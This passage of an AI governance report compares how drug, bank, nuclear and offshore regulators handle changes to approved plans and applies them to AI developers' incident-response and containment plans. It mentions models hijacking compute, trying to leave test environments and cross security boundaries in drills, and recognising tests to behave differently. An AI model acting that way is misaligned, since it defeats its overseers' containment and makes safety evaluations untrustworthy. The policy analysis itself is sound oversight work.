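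Under the plan, the new version had to meet the same targets as the old one. It had to detect significantly more than 30% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear significantly more than 80% of those without it (its specificity). Imvaria also had to show that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points.

| Result in 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
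|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed. It identified 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, three more than the first version, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Under the plan, even a slightly worse version could have passed.

The test has other limits. Imvaria used the same 300 patients to evaluate both versions, and some of the study's authors are Imvaria staff. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)*, which covers the original device, warns that the scans date from 2005 to 2018 and that the results may not apply to newer equipment. These limits don't mean the update was bad, but when FDA approves a test in advance, it also commits itself to the test's weaknesses until somebody changes the plan.

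Sources differ on when FDA authorised this plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say it was part of the original authorisation, which they date to 2024. FDA (2025) lists an authorised plan under a later clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", which Imvaria applied for on 30 June 2025 and received 130 days later, on 7 November. A review of that length is easier to justify if it covers several later updates than if a company has to repeat it for each one.

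Most manufacturers didn't use these plans in the first years they were available. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, or about 17%. Some companies also misunderstood what the plans were for. At a 2025 conference covered by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said that companies still sometimes proposed plans for changes that didn't need a new submission. She recommended that they talk to the agency early.

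The FDA is extending the idea beyond AI. Its draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) covers all medical devices, and *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version among the agency's priorities.

### Living wills for banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted large banks to be able to fail without a government rescue, so the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires them to write resolution plans, or "living wills". These plans explain how the banks could go through bankruptcy quickly and without spreading panic. The requirement mainly covers banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets. The eight most important American groups normally file every two years, and other covered groups every three.

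Each group sends its plan to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The public section summarises the business and the strategy for winding it down. The confidential section can run to thousands of pages and includes details such as how much cash each subsidiary would need. Only the regulators receive the confidential section, because a competitor or a nervous lender could exploit the information in it.

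A bank doesn't need approval before it uses or changes its resolution plan. It has 45 days to notify the regulators of a material merger, a similar transaction, or a fundamental change to its resolution strategy, and it explains other material changes in its next filing. This arrangement makes more sense for banks than it would for AI developers, because a bank's legal structure usually changes more slowly than Anthropic's policy did in 2026.

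The regulators' main power applies after a bank files its plan. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly find that a plan is "not credible" or wouldn't allow an orderly bankruptcy, they tell the bank what is wrong and set a deadline for a revised plan. If the bank doesn't fix the problems, they can require it to hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities. If it still hasn't produced an adequate plan two years after they impose those measures, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

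Both agencies have to agree before any of this can happen. In August 2014 the FDIC found that the plans of 11 large banking groups weren't credible, but the Federal Reserve didn't join the finding. The two agencies told the groups to improve their plans but couldn't impose the formal penalties.

### The April 2016 findings

The agencies first used the power together on 13 April 2016, when they announced their findings on plans that eight American banking groups had filed in July 2015.

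| Banking group | Federal Reserve | FDIC |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Not credible | Not credible |
| Goldman Sachs | No such finding | Not credible |
| Morgan Stanley | Not credible | No such finding |
| Citigroup | No such finding | No such finding |

The five groups in the first row had until 1 October to fix their deficiencies. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley didn't face that deadline, because only one agency had found against each of them. All eight groups, including Citigroup, had to address less serious shortcomings in their next plans.

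In December, the agencies accepted the revisions from four of the five but found that Wells Fargo hadn't fixed two of its three deficiencies. One concerned how its legal entities were arranged, which determines whether buyers can take over parts of a failing group separately. The other concerned shared services, such as computer systems that several subsidiaries depend on. The agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They also threatened to cap the size of some of its existing businesses if it didn't submit an adequate revision by the end of March 2017. It did, and they lifted the restrictions that April.

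The penalty was far milder than closing the bank, which made it easier to use. Regulators could press Wells Fargo over a specific fault while its customers kept banking as usual.

But the process was slow. The agencies took more than nine months to announce their findings and more than 17 months to impose restrictions on Wells Fargo. If the bank had failed during that time, officials would have been working with a plan it had not yet fixed.

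### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its parent company didn't have to file a living will with both agencies because Congress had raised the general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018. A separate FDIC rule covered the bank itself, which submitted its first plan in December 2022, about three months before it failed.

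The plan was of little use against such a fast run. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for about $100 billion more the next day. The FDIC took over the bank without a buyer ready. Two days later, the government promised to protect all deposits, including those above the insurance limit. The FDIC did not agree a sale of most of the business until 26 March, and it initially estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion.

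A better plan might have helped officials find a buyer sooner, but it wouldn't have replaced the money the bank had lost on its investments. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, found that supervisors had identified problems at the bank but hadn't acted forcefully enough to get them fixed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The power to object to a plan after it is filed only helps if officials follow up on their objections.

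The FDIC tightened its rule in 2024. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets have to submit full plans and show that they could quickly give potential buyers the information they need. In April 2025, under new leadership, the FDIC dropped some of the other requirements, including a hypothetical account of how the bank would fail and a strategy based on a temporary "bridge bank". It wanted banks to focus on information that would help it sell a failed bank quickly or run one for a short time.

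There is a good case for no longer requiring banks to invent a failure scenario. The imagined failure may have little in common with the real one, and writing it takes time that staff could spend making sure that buyers can get accurate records over a weekend. But an invented scenario can also expose overly optimistic assumptions, such as those about how fast depositors will leave. The FDIC would lose that benefit unless it tested those assumptions in another way.

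### Waiting for a risky change or rejecting it later

Suppose an AI developer wants to let staff investigate a suspicious training run for three hours, rather than 30 minutes, before pausing it. This change would probably need approval first under a rule like the one for medicines, because it relaxes a safeguard. Cutting the limit from three hours to 30 minutes could take effect as soon as the regulator received the filing.

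Under a rule like the one for banks, both changes could take effect immediately. If the developer filed the longer limit on 18 August 2026, and the regulator took as long as the bank agencies did in 2016, the regulator would object around the beginning of June 2027. The developer would then get more time to respond. That delay might be tolerable for a plan to reorganise subsidiaries, but it is far too long for a limit on how long a dangerous run can continue.

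Sorting changes by risk works best when officials can say beforehand which ones are dangerous. FDA can put a new sterilisation method in the strictest category because it knows what happens when sterilisation fails. A rewrite of a developer's whole response plan is harder to classify, since some parts may be stronger, others weaker, and the effect may depend on how they work together. The regulator would then learn more from reviewing the complete plan than from classifying each edit, but it would need the power to object within days to a change that looks dangerous and to order the developer to restore the old safeguard during the review.

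## What the regimes share, where they differ and what carries over to AI

Suppose an AI developer's incident-response plan promises to tell the authorities about a serious incident within 6 hours of discovery. The developer makes three revisions. First, it corrects its head of security's phone number. Then, a few hours into an incident, it adds a rule that automatically shuts down any model that tries to leave its test environment. A month later, it extends the 6 hours to 24 so that staff can investigate before reporting. The new limit would still meet the reporting deadlines in the American state laws, the EU's code and South Korea's draft, none of which is shorter than 24 hours.

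### The three revisions under each regime

The rules for medicines and banks don't cover incident-response plans, so the last two rows treat the plan as if it were a drug's manufacturing process or a bank's living will.

| Regime | Phone number | Shutdown trigger | Later warning | Who can stop a revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | At once | At once; explained within 30 days if material | Same as the trigger | Nobody |
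| EU code of practice | At once | At once; filed within 5 business days if it is in the framework | Same as the trigger | The Commission, afterwards |
| China's model filing | At once | Probably at once | Probably at once | The internet regulator, if it treats the revision as a change to the filed model |
| South Korea, 2025 draft | At once | At once; reported within a month if material | Same as the trigger | The science ministry, afterwards |
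| FRONTIER Act, July text | At once | At once; explained within 30 days if material | Same as the trigger | The Commerce Department, only by emergency order |
| American reactors | At once; reported within 30 days | The same, if the plan is no less effective | After approval | The NRC |
| British nuclear sites with approved plans | After approval | After approval | After approval | The ONR |
| American pipelines, spill plans | At once | At once; filed within 30 days | Same as the trigger | PHMSA, afterwards |
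| British offshore platforms | At once | After acceptance, if material | After acceptance, if material | The offshore regulator |
| American pipeline and grid cyber plans; New York finance | At once | At once | At once, within legal deadlines | Nobody beforehand |
| Medicines | At once; listed in the annual report | When the FDA receives it | After approval | The FDA |
| Large banks | At once | At once | At once | The Federal Reserve and FDIC jointly, after the next filing |

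Almost every regime lets a company correct a phone number in its plan immediately. The exception is Britain's rule for approved nuclear plans, and even there a company can avoid the delay by keeping phone numbers in a lower-level document.

Only the American rules for reactors and medicines would let the shutdown trigger take effect at once but delay the change to a later warning, because both sets of rules depend on whether a change loosens a safeguard. The British offshore rule depends on whether a change is material, so it could delay the shutdown trigger as long as the later warning. Most of the other regimes would delay neither, so the developer could immediately switch to waiting 24 hours before giving a warning, just as it could correct the phone number.

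In California, the developer could even replace 6 hours with 15 days, the legal limit when nobody's life is in immediate danger. A nuclear company couldn't make a similar edit, because federal regulations require it to notify the authorities within 15 minutes, regardless of its plan. Grid companies must report a successful attack within an hour of identifying it as reportable. For this revision, a short legal deadline would achieve most of what an approval rule would, without an official having to read the plan.

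The shutdown trigger raises a different problem, because an emergency may not leave time to edit the plan. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer could restrict or withdraw a model after release, by measures ranging from blocking one user to destroying the model. In one of its scenarios, set in the middle of the night, a model hijacks computing power meant for other users. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the security team relies on the company's playbook and shuts the model down without asking them.

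American reactor rules reach a similar result by letting a licensed operator depart from the licence in an emergency. AI has no licensed operators, but a law could make each developer name the people who hold this power. The exception should cover only steps that limit what a model can do. Otherwise, a developer could delay calling the authorities by arguing that its staff were too busy with containment.

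### How often plans change, and what counts as weaker

Drug regulators approve products one at a time, and a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI is closer to banking, where a failure in a company's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They would therefore apply the rules to companies that spend heavily on AI, for example more than $1 billion a year on research and development, whatever models those companies build.

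Their argument suits incident response well because a developer may use the same response team and shutdown rules for many models. Rules about individual models, such as China's review before launch, could easily miss one of their examples, a developer that quietly abolishes an internal safeguard. Under their approach, a company might have to disclose its precautions at regular intervals and report major decisions in between. They don't settle whether the company should also need approval. They describe options from disclosure to nuclear-style inspection and note that the two of them might choose differently.

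Banking is a poor model for how quickly an AI regulator should respond, though. Bank regulators took nine months to reply in 2016. In that time, a company revising its policy as often as Anthropic does would have replaced the text several times.

Under the reactor test, only changes that weaken the plan need approval. Applying it requires an approved plan and a list of functions to compare the change with, and American law provides neither for AI. But some developers now have time limits that a regulator could use to judge changes. OpenAI, for example, allows 30 minutes to investigate a suspicious run before pausing it, and extending that to three hours would clearly be weaker.

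A change to what the limit covers would be harder to spot. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the limit applies to training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's tool use once it decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. If OpenAI later moved a model out of the covered group, the plan would still contain the 30-minute limit, but the limit would no longer apply to that model.

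Some changes also strengthen one function while weakening another. The automatic trigger would contain an escaping model faster, but a false alarm could cut off a hospital that depends on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see too many false alarms stop treating alerts as emergencies. A workable test would list functions such as detection, pausing, notification and restart separately, and require approval if a change weakened any of them.

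A weakening test that covered whole safety frameworks would require approval for many revisions. Of the 12 dated revisions and announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI compared earlier, six included at least one weaker commitment, and four of those six also included an improvement. The test would often delay improvements too, unless the regulator could approve parts of a revision separately.

### Safety cases and OpenAI's internal approval

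OpenAI now has a form of prior approval, given by its own executives. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats a full safety case, the kind of argument that British offshore operators submit, as a "north star". It concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

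*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews training runs. After staff write the safety case, someone else looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff later find a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should immediately start a plan to pause every affected run. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and it acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing releases.

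This procedure covers some decisions that a rule on plan changes would miss, such as OpenAI's restart of its cyber evaluations on 7 July. If OpenAI had needed a valid safety case to restart them, it would at least have had to explain what the agents had been doing and why the risk had passed.

However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and delay costs the company money. A regulator could improve on this by asking for the safety case and the dissent report together, even without the power to approve either. The dissent report would be especially useful to an official with little time, because someone who knows the system would already have looked for the weakest points.

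Safety cases may transfer better to training than to public release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case covers a system in a given context. For an offshore operator, the context is one platform with known equipment. A training run inside a sealed cluster is somewhat similar. Once a developer releases the model, millions of people use it for purposes the developer may never have considered, and no single argument can cover all those uses in much detail.

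### Drills and secrecy

AI developers can rehearse a disaster more realistically than oil companies can. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. A regulator could watch such an exercise, time the staff's response and compare it with the plan.

But a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. According to 卜's report, OpenAI's guidelines tell staff to track this problem. A drill can therefore measure how fast people respond to an alert much more reliably than whether the containment would hold. Regulators could still learn a great deal from the response times, since OpenAI's staff had two alerts before the Hugging Face breach and didn't stop the evaluations for good after either.

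Secrecy is easiest to justify for the revisions that least need outside scrutiny. The head of security's phone number and the exact conditions that trigger a shutdown would help an intruder. Knowing that the company waits up to 24 hours before calling the authorities would help an intruder less, and the public has more reason to object to that delay.

None of these rules would help much once a model's weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models whose developers still control access, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. For an openly released model, most of the useful planning has to happen before release.

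### How many reviewers an agency would need

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies. If each made five material revisions a year, about Anthropic's pace in 2026, and each revision took 20 reviewer-days, or four people working for a week, an agency would need roughly 1,200 reviewer-days a year to review them for approval. The 20 days are a guess, because no agency has reviewed these plans for approval.

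12 developers × 5 revisions × 20 reviewer-days = 1,200 reviewer-days a year.

If each reviewer has 200 days a year for this work, the agency needs six reviewers. It would need one and a half if each revision took 5 reviewer-days, and 18 if each took 60. Even 18 is far fewer than the 242 positions the Department of Homeland Security had for its chemical programme.

Finding the right 18 people could still be difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators' technical competence to remain scarce however much money is available. ARI proposes dedicated funding and hiring powers, perhaps using the special pay rules of a national laboratory. It thinks the government will eventually run short of capacity rather than competence, but that prediction is about continuously examining every developer. If the regulator only has to read revisions, a shortage of competence will probably limit it more than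 a shortage of capacity.

Now suppose an incident reveals a weakness that all twelve developers share, and each files one extra revision in the same week. That adds 240 reviewer-days. If the agency reviews filings in the order they arrive, the delays look like this:

| Reviewers | Share of time that ordinary filings take | Wait for the last of the 12 extra revisions | Time until the backlog is gone |
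|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 10 weeks | Never |
| 8 | 75% | 8 weeks | 7 months |
| 12 | 50% | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |

With six reviewers, the agency has no spare time, so every later filing would also wait about 10 weeks. To respond quickly after a shared incident, an agency has to employ reviewers who look underused in ordinary months, and a legislature may be tempted to cut their positions.

Most of the extra revisions would presumably fix the weakness, so the delay would also leave it in place longer. If only changes that weaken a commitment needed approval, those fixes could take effect immediately, and the ordinary workload would fall too. Three reviewers could handle it if half of the revisions contained a weaker commitment, as in the small sample from Anthropic and OpenAI.

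### The case for each rule

Supporters of prior approval can point out that some failures are irreversible. If a developer loosens its plan and someone steals its model, a regulator's later objection won't undo the theft. In its list of minimum requirements for a federal law, ARI claims that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* goes beyond plan approval by proposing an independent oversight body with statutory authority and listing licensing before deployment among the possible means of enforcement.

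An official who approves a plan approves only its text. Federal agencies approved the spill plans of BP and Enbridge, but neither company could do what its plan suggested when oil spilled. Officials reviewing AI developers' plans would have less experience to draw on than those who reviewed the spill plans. Prior approval makes the most sense for a few specific promises that an outsider can check, such as who may shut a model down and how quickly.

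Notification is quick, takes little administrative work, and leaves the developer clearly responsible for its plan. It also lets officials learn how these plans work before anyone writes stricter rules. But if the agency can only receive filings, it cannot stop the developer's 24-hour rule from taking effect. A power to object would give it the legal means to do so, but officials would also have to follow up, which bank supervisors failed to do forcefully enough at Silicon Valley Bank.

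Private verifiers could include specialists the government can't hire, and they could read the detailed playbooks on the developer's premises. Ball has separately argued for private governance of AI. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht shares that market-driven vision but sees limits to the proposal for transformative AI systems and in "securitised environments", where national security takes over from ordinary competition. A failed containment plan could also do the most harm in those settings.

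The more familiar objection is that a verifier may go easy on a client it wants to keep. ARI has a good answer. If a mature market develops, each developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their assessments would trigger a further review. The developer would pay for two examinations, but a lenient verifier would run a real risk of being caught.

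Requiring approval only for changes that weaken a plan focuses reviewers' time where the danger is greatest. The main weakness of this rule is that the company decides whether a change weakens its plan. Companies that closed American reactors in 2013 misapplied that test at three sites. Twelve AI developers would be much easier to check. If each sent the agency the full text of its plan on the day of every change, a reviewer could spend a day comparing each new version with the old one. At five revisions per developer each year, that would take 60 days, less than a third of one person's working time.

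A developer could also avoid the rule by promising very little in its first plan. Minimum requirements would limit this, but developers might still hesitate to tighten a safeguard if they needed permission to loosen it. OpenAI might have hesitated to set a 30-minute limit if it had expected to wait months for permission to try 45 minutes. The regulator could let a developer label a new safeguard as a trial, which would lapse after 90 days unless the developer confirmed it. Developers could then drop a trial safeguard without approval, but only one they would not otherwise have promised.

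### Blame, competition and frozen practice

If an approved plan fails, the officials who approved it will share the blame. After 2010 the Minerals Management Service was broken up, and investigators criticised the pipeline regulator for approving Enbridge's plan. But few people hear about a good change that an agency held up for six months. Officials therefore have more reason to fear a hasty approval than a slow one, and they may keep asking for more information unless the law sets a deadline.

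Whether approval protects a company in court depends mostly on the law. *Wyeth v Levine* suggests that approval is less likely to protect developers from liability if they can strengthen their plans immediately. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by copying ARI's blueprint, under which no examination result gives a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability.

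The effect on competition is harder to predict. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. A large company can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than a new one, so OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the rules would be harmless to its rivals. A capability threshold could cover a small company with one very powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would exempt that company and cover only a handful of American firms, but it would miss a dangerous model built cheaply.

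An approval requirement would burden a fast-growing developer most when it first crossed the threshold. Its established competitors could keep operating under their approved plans while its own first plan waited for review behind their revisions. Temporary permission to operate, as in the offshore oil rules, would be a reasonable fix, though for AI it would have to last weeks or months rather than two years.

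Approval can also preserve bad practice. Regulators approved nearly identical spill-response plans from oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico, and several of the plans mentioned protecting walruses, which don't live there. AI companies may soon have a common text to copy too. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. An agency with few experts would be tempted to approve any plan that met the body's standard, which three of the largest developers would have helped write.

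Requiring approval only for weakening changes would reduce this problem, because a developer could still improve on the standard without asking. It wouldn't help with safeguards that turn out to be mistakes, like the three-month testing deadline that Anthropic blamed for rushed evaluations, and there has to be some way to remove those. ARI would end its scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with reviews in the later years. That is useful as a last resort, but the leading developers could each revise their plans dozens of times before then.
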